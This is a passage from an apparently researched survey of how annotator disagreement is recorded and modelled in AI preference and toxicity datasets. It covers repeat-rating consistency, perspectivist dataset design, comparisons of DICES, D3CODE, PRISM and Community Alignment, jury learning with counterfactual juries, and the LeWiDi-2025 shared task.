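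A 68% repeat rate has more than one explanation. Leaving aside ties, it could arise if 36% of the choices were completely firm and the rest were coin tosses, which would mean that many of the choices reflected non-attitudes. It could also arise with no non-attitudes at all, if everyone had a favorite and picked it 80% of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't show which explanation was right, since under both, annotators would give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases.

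Annotators are more consistent on other judgments. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. It is probably easier to judge whether two texts are similar than to decide which one you would rather read.

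People can also disagree without being unsure. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. They could choose several labels but chose only one 83% of the time, so much of the disagreement was between people who each gave a clear answer.

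### What a dataset needs

Developers need to plan how to tell these cases apart before they collect votes. The cheapest step is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a $5,000 annotation job, a 5% repeat rate would add about $250. The repeats give only a rough estimate of any one person's consistency. Over 16 repeated choices between two options, someone guessing at random would match their own earlier answers about 8 times, give or take 2, and someone who picks their preferred option 80% of the time would match about 11 times.

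Rewording items shows whether annotators are reacting to the phrasing, and the instructions should be reworded for the same reason. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. The order of the two answers should be random, and it should be swapped when an item is repeated, because otherwise an annotator who always clicks on the left-hand answer would look perfectly consistent.

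Short written reasons help with the splits that repetition can't explain. They would show, for example, that one annotator was thinking of 1957 and another of 1963. They can also reveal when annotators chose the same label for different reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators who gave the same label had understood the text differently on about 13% of items. Bruno and Denis both voted for the religious answer to the grief question, but one may have liked its faith and the other its warmth.

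Finally, annotators need a way to say that they have no preference. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered "about the same" as a choice, participants used it for 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, or 18%. A forced choice would have recorded each of those as a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, which separates annotators who like both answers equally from those who can't judge them. A cluster of "cannot judge" responses suggests that the question is unclear or that the annotators don't know enough to answer it.

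## How is a dataset built that keeps each person's judgment?

Repeated items, written reasons and "cannot judge" answers help a developer only if each response stays linked to the annotator who gave it. Annotation projects commonly break that link when they merge votes. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025 and called this pattern a "consensus trap". Researchers assume every item has one correct label, so they treat disagreement as technical noise.

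### Perspectivism and its two forms

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty made an early case against giving each example a single correct label. They asked crowd workers how two highlighted medical terms in a sentence were related, for instance whether a drug treats a disease. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, all the workers chose "treats". Another sentence said antibiotics were in short supply during World War II, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Some workers chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". The second sentence is less clear, and a single label would hide that.

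Stricter instructions can remove such splits without improving the labels. Aroyo and Welty cite an older project whose guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. In one of the project's sentences, Monica Lewinsky comes somewhere to get away from the nation's capital, but the guidelines required annotators to label her as being in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with each other, but on a reading that many of them would probably reject.

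In these examples, the disagreement comes mostly from the text. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) extended the argument to disagreement that comes from people's backgrounds and opinions. In what they call weak perspectivism, researchers gather many judgments of each item but may still reduce them to one label before training. This includes meetings in which experts argue and then settle on a single answer. In strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the labels when they train or test the model.

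In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) define the weak form more narrowly, as collecting and analyzing separate labels. The experts' meeting wouldn't count under that definition, since it leaves no separate labels.

The simplest way to meet the strong definition is to copy each item into the training data once for every label it received, pairing each copy with one of those labels. Like soft labels, the copies don't show who gave which label, so a dataset can meet the definition without annotator identifiers.

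A dataset needs to keep each person's label for testing as well as training. Frenda and colleagues note that researchers who train models on several labels per item typically still test them against merged labels. If such a test counts only which answer the model ranks first, a model that gives the religious answer to the grief question a 60% chance of winning scores no better than one that gives it 99%.

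The Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online document from the same research community, makes more modest requests. According to Frenda and colleagues, it asked readers not to publish datasets with only merged labels, to promote perspectivist methods to their colleagues, and to send in links to relevant papers and datasets. The first request is well justified, because researchers can merge separate labels later but can't recover them from a majority label. Prabhakaran, Davani and Diaz add in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that merged labels often obscure systematic disagreements between people of different social and cultural backgrounds.

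Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that keeping each person's judgment has drawbacks. Researchers have to pay more annotators and may have to change standard training methods, and without an agreed correct answer it is harder to measure how well a model performs.

### What to record about each annotator

At minimum, each judgment needs an identifier for the person who made it, which can be a random number. In NLPositionality, a dataset that includes hate speech ratings, the number identifies a session instead, so someone who took part twice may appear as two people.

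Identifiers also let researchers look for careless workers without penalizing everyone who dissents. Aroyo and Welty flag a worker as low quality only if that worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other individual worker. Carla and Elise both prefer the secular answer, so this rule wouldn't flag either of them. But if Elise were the only person in the pool with her views, researchers using the rule could mistake her for someone who clicks at random.

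Background data on annotators shows which kinds of people disagree. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found comments from social media. They recorded each person's region, age, gender and self-rated social standing, and gave everyone a 36-statement questionnaire on moral values. One example is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." The questionnaire directly measures some of the values that age and country don't reveal.

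Collecting all this information puts annotators' privacy at risk. Davani and colleagues let people describe their gender in their own words or decline to answer, but they set recruitment quotas only for men and women, because recording a non-binary gender is unsafe for annotators in many countries. Small groups are also easy to identify. Only one of the 554 annotators in the region that the paper calls the Indian Cultural Sphere was listed as neither a man nor a woman. A file that gave region and gender would single out that person's ratings and their answers about morality and social standing.

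Even simple categories can be hard to compare across countries. When Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, they lacked good census data on ethnicity for several countries, so they recorded whether annotators in France were immigrants and whether those in India were Indo-Aryan, Dravidian or other. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) prefer country of birth to nationality, partly because crowd workers with two passports may report the one that earns them higher wages.

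Asking annotators for written explanations is useful but can change who takes part. Community Alignment includes an explanation for 44% of its comparisons. In one explanation, the annotator liked an answer because it recognized that every child develops at their own pace. The team wanted to audit the explanations centrally, so annotators in all five countries had to write them in English. This requirement excluded people who speak no English, and it may have made it harder to recruit people with less education.

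Annotators in different regions may also use the option "I do not understand this message" at different rates. In D3CODE, where all the comments were in English, annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe used it for about 6% of items, and those in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region for about 2%. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood the English comments less well. Some annotators in the regions with the lower rate may have guessed when they were unsure, which would leave their guesses in the data.

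### How many people per item, and how many items per person

A developer who can pay for 10,000 judgments could have one person judge each of 10,000 items, or ten people judge each of 1,000. The first option covers more topics, but the second shows where people disagree.

Aroyo and Welty found that the mix of labels for their medical sentences stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, though they warn that the number probably depends on the subject. Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for yes-or-no questions, so that a majority can be statistically significant. Five annotators answering at random would all agree one time in 16, so even a unanimous vote among five is weak evidence. With 12, a split of 10 to 2 or wider would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

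Finding the majority answer is easier than measuring the size of the minority. If 60% of a population prefers the religious answer, a random sample of 10 people will typically miss that figure by about 15 percentage points, and a sample of 50 by about 7. Each group that the developer wants to compare needs a large enough sample of its own. At least 24 people rated each comment in D3CODE, including at least three from each of eight regions. With only three yes-or-no ratings, a region's share of yes answers can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. D3CODE is therefore much better for comparing regions over thousands of comments than for showing what Latin Americans think of any one comment.

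Dataset builders face a similar choice about how many items to give each person. D3CODE gave each person 40 items, which took a median of 13 minutes. Raters for DICES-990 judged far more. This dataset, which *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced to capture how different populations perceive safety, contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Published counts of its raters differ, perhaps because researchers filtered them differently. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers, lists 173 raters and an average of 72 responses per question, while Saakyan and colleagues list 119 raters and about 52 per conversation. By either count, the average rater judged more than 400 conversations. That many ratings give a detailed picture of each person's standards, though fatigue may have affected some of them.

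### Crossed and nested designs

Suppose Brazilian annotators rate comments from Brazilian websites for offensiveness, and French annotators rate comments from French websites. On a five-point scale, the Brazilian average is 3.2 and the French average 2.6. Either the Brazilian annotators are stricter or the comments they rated are more offensive, and we can't tell which from these ratings.

This is a nested design, in which each group rates its own items. In a crossed design, both groups rate the same items. The table shows what each explanation would predict:

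| Annotators | Comments | Average if only the annotators differ | Average if only the comments differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian | Brazilian | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Brazilian | French | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| French | Brazilian | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| French | French | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The two explanations predict different numbers only in the middle rows. A crossed design collects those rows as well as the first and last, which are the only ones a nested design collects.

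The same point holds in general. Saakyan and colleagues start from a model in which person $i$ gives item $j$ the rating

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how strict the person is, $v_j$ is how severe the item is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Leaving aside that remainder, which tends to average out, the gap between the Brazilian and French averages is

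$$\bar{y}_B - \bar{y}_F = (\bar{u}_B - \bar{u}_F) + (\bar{v}_B - \bar{v}_F)$$

If both groups rate the same items, the second bracket is zero and the gap reflects only the people. If they rate different items, only the sum of the two brackets can be measured. Hiring more annotators makes the estimate of that sum more precise but doesn't help separate the two.

In a crossed design, each item gets ratings from every group, though not necessarily from every person. This also makes it possible to see disagreements that don't show up in the groups' overall averages. For example, Brazilians might be stricter than the other group about jokes on religion but more relaxed about swearing, and the two averages could still be equal.

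Even when every group rates the same items, the groups can differ in other ways, such as age. In D3CODE, 60% of the annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa were 18 to 30 years old, compared with 31% of those from Oceania, so a difference between the two regions' ratings could be partly due to age. Saakyan and colleagues found eight safety datasets that record both demographic and geographic background, and none of them balanced its annotators on both.

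Researchers sometimes have good reasons to use a nested design, in which annotators from each culture rate different items. For example, a question about when Malaysia became independent would mean little to most people in France. In CulturalFrames, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images, people from each culture rated a separate set of images for stereotypes.

In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, people rate answers in their own conversations. This helps because they know what they wanted from the chatbot. But a low score may come from a strict rater or a bad answer. Researchers can estimate how strict each person is only if they assume that everyone's conversations went about equally well.

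### Four datasets compared

The figures for PRISM and Community Alignment come mostly from Zhang and colleagues.

| | DICES-990 | D3CODE | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | Offensiveness of online comments | Answers to their own prompts | Which of four answers they prefer |
| Annotators | 119 or 173 | 4,309 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
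| Countries | US and India | 21 | 75 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Size | 990 conversations | 4,554 comments | 27,172 comparisons | 233,319 comparisons |
| People per item | 52 or 72 on average | At least 24 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Items per person | Over 400 | 40 | 19 comparisons (median) | 67 comparisons (median) |
| Language | English | English | 99% English | 66% not English |
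| Design | Crossed | Crossed | Own conversations | Shared prompts and own prompts |

None of the four datasets can show how often people disagree about ordinary chatbot answers. DICES contains deliberate provocations. For half of D3CODE, Davani and colleagues picked comments that had probably divided earlier annotators, and another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The high rate of contested items is still useful for studying disagreement.

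DICES and D3CODE also don't contain preference comparisons. They could help a developer train a safety filter that accounts for different views, but they can't show which of two acceptable answers people would rather read. PRISM and Community Alignment can, at least for the answers annotators saw.

### The answers people can choose from

A dataset can keep every vote and still miss what people want if it wasn't among the answers they were offered. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their survey of 15,000 people. They compiled 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and showed each participant 20 of them with four short answers each. Two answers reflected opposite ends of a value axis, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that wrote all four. For 70% of the prompts, the answers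 varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. The rest dealt with individualism or gender roles.

A participant scored 1 for each secular-rational answer they chose, 0.5 for each balanced one and 0 for each traditional one, and the average was their position on that axis. The other axis worked the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival.

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to compare each model's answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers match only 41% of human preference scores.

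That figure counts people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two axes. A single unusually traditional model could therefore have raised the figure even if the other 20 had stayed the same. The models date from early 2025 or before.

The individual scores are also rough. Zhang and colleagues excluded every choice of the default answer because it usually duplicated one end of the axis. Americans had picked the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. If the prompts were divided evenly, a typical American saw about seven for each axis, and only about three of those choices count toward the score. People who picked at random among the other three answers would also cluster around the middle and scatter into all four quadrants. Some of the spread surely reflects real differences, but some must be chance, so the 41%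 could be too high or too low.

People chose the default answers clearly more often than the 25% expected from random picking. In Brazil and India, however, most choices went to the other three answers, some of which an ordinary preference dataset might never have offered.

### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running the same prompt several times with some randomness in word choice, a method called temperature sampling. The answers tend to express the same values in different words. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, and all four answers began with "Of course!"

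On average across the models, only 15% of four-answer sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer. If each answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 answers per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer, which is more than an annotator would want to read.

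Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the set contains one kind of answer, another of the same kind becomes less likely. One of GPT-4o's answers suggested taking just five minutes to start the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't mention either axis, so the models could evidently already write such answers.

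### The training comparison

The team then tested whether the wider choice helps a model learn a preference. They took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the data. In the first, a single Llama model wrote the candidate answers by temperature sampling. The second kept PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. In the third, the same Llama model wrote diverse answers on request.

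GPT-4o then replaced the human annotators. For each of the four values, it picked the candidate that expressed that value most strongly, and the team used these picks to train two Llama models. Finally, GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the originals. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for the larger model after fine-tuning and direct preference optimization:

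| Value to learn | One model, temperature sampling | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Changing the instruction to one model helped far more than adding 20 models. The other training methods mostly gave similar results, though the contrast was sometimes smaller. With ordinary candidates, the smaller model still reached 68% for self-expression. Zhang and colleagues say that diverse answers improved win rates for all methods and values, but their results contain an exception. When they only showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices, it won 43% of comparisons with diverse candidates and 49% with PRISM's original answers.

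The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results. On 120 comparisons that the team labeled by hand, it was correct about 86% of the time on the traditional axis and 78% on the survival axis. Zhang and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't undermine their main point, since a method that can't learn even the judge's own preferences from ordinary candidates clearly lacks the right data. This defends the negative result well, but the positive result is weaker, as they acknowledge, because they fixed the two axes in advance and didn't test whether diverse candidates help with other values. The experiment also used no human votes, which are less consistent than an AI judge's votes when it is told to look for one value.

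### What the released dataset contains

Community Alignment applies the method to real people. Its 3,603 annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose the best of four answers at each turn, producing 233,319 four-way comparisons. In the first turn, three answers came from the instruction to be diverse and the fourth was Llama's default. In later turns, all four came from the instruction.

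The team told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. It also included test questions in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. Recruitment was harder than expected. Many annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and India's sample was 69% male. The team ran a second round of recruitment and identified a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance education. In the United States, 77% of all annotators had at least a post-secondary degree.

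The shared prompts are the most valuable part of the dataset for studying disagreement, because 2,582 of them have judgments from at least ten people each. Within a country, this gives researchers the overlap between annotators that PRISM lacks. Annotators in different countries mostly saw the prompts in translation, so differences in their choices may have come from the wording.

The shared prompts also avoid many of the subjects on which people's values clash most. Llama wrote the first drafts of these prompts, and its instructions ruled out politics, human rights, hate speech and emotional health, among other topics. Annotators could raise these topics in their own prompts, and the team encouraged them to talk about religion, family or politics, but usually only one person judged the answers to those prompts. The grief question would probably have been too sensitive for the shared set.

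## How does jury learning predict and combine individual annotators?

A dataset that keeps every annotator's judgments still covers only the items those annotators saw. A system in use keeps receiving new comments and questions, and developers can't ask the annotators about each one. Jury learning instead uses a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would judge a new item. The developer decides which kinds of annotators should sit on a panel, and the system combines the panel's predicted judgments into a verdict.

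*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on toxicity ratings. In the dataset, five people had rated each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only 20 comments. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

### Predicting one person's rating

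The design borrows from recommender systems, which predict how much a subscriber will like a film from that person's past ratings and other people's. Usually some people have already rated the film, but in jury learning nobody has rated the new comment, so the model has to use the comment's text.

The network takes in three things and represents each as a list of numbers:

- **The comment.** BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, produces numbers that reflect the comment's content.
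- **The annotator.** Each person has their own numbers, which start out random. Training adjusts them to capture how this person differs from others in the same groups.
- **The groups.** These cover gender, race, education, political affiliation, age, whether the person is a parent, and whether religion is important to them. Everyone in a group shares its numbers, so each member's ratings help to set them.

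The network then learns which combinations of annotator and comment features affect the rating. For example, it might learn that one annotator is strict about insults to religion but relaxed about swearing. It outputs a single number, its prediction of that annotator's rating for the comment.

Twenty ratings give the model little information about an annotator, since each annotator's list alone has 32 numbers. The model therefore also uses data from annotators with similar ratings or backgrounds. Gordon and colleagues warn that it can rely on this data too much and predict that an unusual person will rate the way those annotators do.

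### Filling twelve seats

Suppose a website has to classify a comment that mocks people who pray. The developer gives 4 of the 12 jury seats to annotators who say religion is important to them and 8 to annotators who say it isn't. The system fills the seats by drawing annotators at random from each group, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predicted ratings. It labels the comment "toxic" if the average is 1 or more.

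Another draw might produce another verdict, so the system repeats the process many times and takes the median of the jury averages. Statisticians call this a median of means. Gordon and colleagues used 100 juries, but five are enough to show the idea (the numbers are invented):

| Jury | Sum of the 4 religious jurors' ratings | Sum of the 8 other jurors' ratings | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
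| 1 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0.95 | Not toxic |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 1.12 | Toxic |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 0.88 | Not toxic |
| 4 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 0.86 | Not toxic |
| 5 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 1.03 | Toxic |

The median is 0.95, so the comment stays up. The system also reports that only three of the five juries agreed with this verdict, a sign that the case is close. Taking the median protects against an unusual jury or a few badly predicted jurors, but not against a model that is wrong about most people in the same direction.

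Averaging also lets a minority with strong feelings decide the verdict. If all four religious jurors gave the comment a 4 and the other eight gave it a 0, the average would be 1.33 and the verdict "toxic", although two thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong. For yes-or-no labels, the method uses a majority vote, so the verdict would be "not toxic".

A developer can also allocate jury seats differently depending on the comment. For example, they could keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women whenever a comment includes the #MeToo hashtag.

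The annotators rated a batch of comments once, without agreeing to serve as jurors, and the model now predicts their votes on comments they have never seen. They can't hear opposing arguments or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues accept that their juries do not deliberate, and say they took only two ideas from the courtroom, a group that votes and a process for selecting it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the name poor when applied to AI alignment, because a real jury decides what it is lawful to conclude, whereas these methods add up people's preferences.

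Jury learning also adds to the privacy risk of recording annotators' backgrounds, because a jury with seats for gay annotators requires a record of which annotators are gay. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators of this risk before they start. People could then decline, but they wouldn't know which verdicts their predicted votes will decide.

### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

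Gordon and colleagues define a counterfactual jury as the set of seats closest to the original jury's that gives the opposite result. It could show someone whose comment was removed how different the jury would have had to be to keep it up.

Let $p_k$ be the number of seats that group $k$ has now and $s_k$ the rating predicted for that group. To turn "not toxic" into "toxic", a standard optimization program looks for new seat numbers $p_k^*$ that solve

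$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1$$

where every $p_k^*$ is a whole number and none is negative.

In the prayer example, suppose the predicted rating is 1.8 for religious annotators and 0.5 for the others. The current jury of four religious jurors and eight others averages (4 × 1.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.93. With five religious jurors and seven others, the average is 1.04, so giving one more seat to a religious juror reverses the verdict.

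Squaring the changes matters once there are more than two groups. If one group gains two seats, taking both from a single other group gives a sum of 2² + 2² = 8, while taking one from each of two groups gives 1 + 1 + 2² = 6. The program minimizes this sum, so it spreads the loss.

A verdict that depends on one seat in 12 is fragile, and a user who knows this has something specific to contest. The calculation can't determine whether four or five seats is the right number. It also uses one prediction per group, so with an average of 1.04, which is close to the threshold, many randomly drawn juries would probably still vote "not toxic".

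### How accurate were the predicted jurors?

Gordon and colleagues compared their model with a standard classifier, a BERTweet model trained on the combined labels. The classifier gives each comment one rating, regardless of who is judging it. The errors below are average distances from the true rating, in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

| What the model had to predict | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
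|---|---|---|
| One person's rating, all test comments | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| One person's rating, jurors chosen by moderators | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| The average rating of ten people | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The large improvement in the top two rows is unsurprising, as Gordon and colleagues say, because a classifier that gives one answer per comment can't match annotators who disagree with each other. A version of their model that was given each annotator's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81 on all test comments, so most of the gain came from including each annotator's identity.

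In the bottom row, where the jury model scores better on the task the standard classifier was built for, only the jury model was given information about which ten people had rated each comment. A website judging a new comment has no such panel to match. The result shows that the jury model can reproduce the verdict of a known panel, but it doesn't show that the model estimates public opinion better.

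Jury learning's published error was lowest (0.57) for Hispanic annotators, the smallest of the four racial groups reported, with 424 people in the test set. The model might be expected to do worst on small groups, because it has to borrow the most from other annotators to make those predictions. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, and jury learning narrowed the gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

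That breakdown doesn't cover non-binary, Native American or Pacific Islander annotators, though, and combining traits quickly produces small groups. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), each combination of demographic categories contained 31 annotators on average, with a standard deviation of 142, so a few combinations held most of the people and many held hardly anyone.

A model can also perform poorly for people outside small demographic groups. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) scored its models separately on the 10% of annotators for whom they performed worst. On one dataset, every method scored zero for these annotators because its top prediction never matched the label they had chosen.

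### What moderators did with the seats

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all from Discord, to each fill a 12-seat jury for an imaginary platform. They analyzed 16 of the juries, excluding two because the moderators had taken the category "Other" to mean "anyone". The dataset implied a jury that was 74% White, with about three non-White members, but the moderators chose about nine, or 2.9 times as many. They gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times the share implied by the dataset.

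The form they filled in probably contributed to this, because it listed seven racial categories, and spreading the seats evenly across them would produce a jury that was 86% non-White. The average jury included 5.7 of the seven categories, and 13 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason.

On average, the moderators' juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of annotators disagreed on those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

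Gordon and colleagues credit the 14% to the more diverse juries, but their comparison changed both the makeup of the annotator group and the model making the predictions. A jury in the dataset's own proportions would surely also have disagreed with the standard classifier on some comments. Running that jury through the jury learning model would show how much of the 14% comes from the jury's makeup.

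The biggest objection is that whoever runs the system picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame its jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting the public try other juries, but nothing in the method forces a company to do either. Still, a classifier trained on majority labels also has an implied jury, 74% White in this case, which nobody has to choose or defend.

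### Other ways to model a person

A simpler design gives each annotator a separate output. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used one language model to read the text and added a small final layer, or head, for each annotator. They tested it on posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labeled as hate speech or not. A majority vote of the predicted labels matched the real majority slightly better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 against 57.3. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label model. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and lowered the score to 53.5, because each model learned only from the posts one person had labeled.

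The Gab annotators had labeled about 4,800 posts each, and the design works less well when people label far fewer. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labeled for emotions by 82 people, some heads had no positive examples to learn from, and the design beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 least active annotators, it did better on four, though the margins were within the noise. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) also found that heads for people with few labels were poorly trained. Gordon and colleagues had only 20 ratings per person, so they could hardly have used separate heads.

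Developers can make better use of a limited annotation budget by choosing who labels each text. *ACTOR* (2023) lets a model with one head per annotator select both the next text and the person who should label it. It used around 30% of the annotation budget and performed about as well as full training.

Another solution is to pool people who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this for 40 datasets in 18 languages. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on texts both had labeled, sorted the annotators into a few clusters, and trained the model to predict each cluster's label. Overall, this worked better than modeling each annotator or using majority labels. The method also needs only anonymous identifiers, whereas a jury with seats for particular groups requires demographic data. But each cluster's label is decided by majority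 vote, so the view of someone who agrees with nobody is still lost. Belay and colleagues also tested against merged labels, a common practice that hides minority views.

All of these methods are limited to people who have already labeled something. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including rating politeness and offensiveness. Adding an annotator's identifier to the text greatly improved predictions for people in the training data. Neither an identifier nor information about age, gender, race and education noticeably improved predictions for new people. A developer who needs jurors from a group missing from the dataset will have to recruit people from that group and collect their labels.

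### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Researchers now compare such methods in a shared competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, which had 15 teams, four datasets and two tasks. Systems predicted each item's soft label in Task A and the label that each named annotator gave in Task B.

The table shows the Task B errors of the top three teams. For irony and inference, the figures are the percentage of wrong labels. For sarcasm and paraphrases, they are the average distance from the true rating, as a percentage of the scale's range.

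| Dataset | Annotators | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies, yes or no, nine languages | 506 | 28.9 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| Sarcasm in conversations, 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 23.9 |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases, −5 to 5 | 4 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 36.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it | 4 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 12.4 | 34.5 |

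Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both tasks, with an average rank of 1.5 in each. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, first on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, and then on the competition data, one annotator at a time. To predict an annotator's label for a new item, they put as many of that person's past labels as would fit into the prompt (about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm), added the new item, and read off the probability the model gave each possible label.

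Much of the accuracy came from the annotators' past labels. When Sorensen and Choi cut these to a single example, the error rose from 15.6 to 18.5 for sarcasm and from 11.9 to 21.6 for paraphrases. Removing the annotators' demographic details barely changed the error.

DeMeVa came second without any training. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten of each annotator's past labels and asked it to predict the next one. The model picked up personal habits, such as one annotator's tendency to rate unrelated questions 0 when the others gave negative scores. It also tended to predict agreement wherever a text looked simple. In one seemingly simple exchange, someone recalls when a few small coins could last a day, and another user replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic.

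The irony results are a reason for caution about predicted jurors. The winner got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a program that always guessed the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that program. Systems did much better on the two datasets with only four annotators, each of whom had labeled hundreds of items and written explanations. twinhter, a smaller model trained on every pair of text and annotator, came first on those datasets. But their test sets had just 50 items each, and the same four people appeared in training and testing. None of the four datasets tested predictions for new annotators.

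For Task A, the top three teams all predicted individual annotators' responses and then combined them, as jury learning does. But two teams that modeled only the overall distribution of responses tied for first place on one dataset each, so predicting individuals wasn't essential.

### Learning how a person reasons

Two annotators can choose the same label for different reasons, so researchers have more recently tried to predict the reasons too. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used the two LeWiDi datasets that include written explanations. They first checked whether each annotator has a recognizable way of explaining labels. Given a single label and explanation, a classifier picked the right annotator out of four 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it averaged over 50 examples by the same person, it was right 96% of the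 time.

They then trained models to imitate each annotator. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on what that person wrote. Their method adds pairs of answers to the same item, one by the target annotator and one by another annotator, and trains the model to prefer the target's. For the inference task, both answers in a pair have the same label, so the model has to learn the difference in reasoning.

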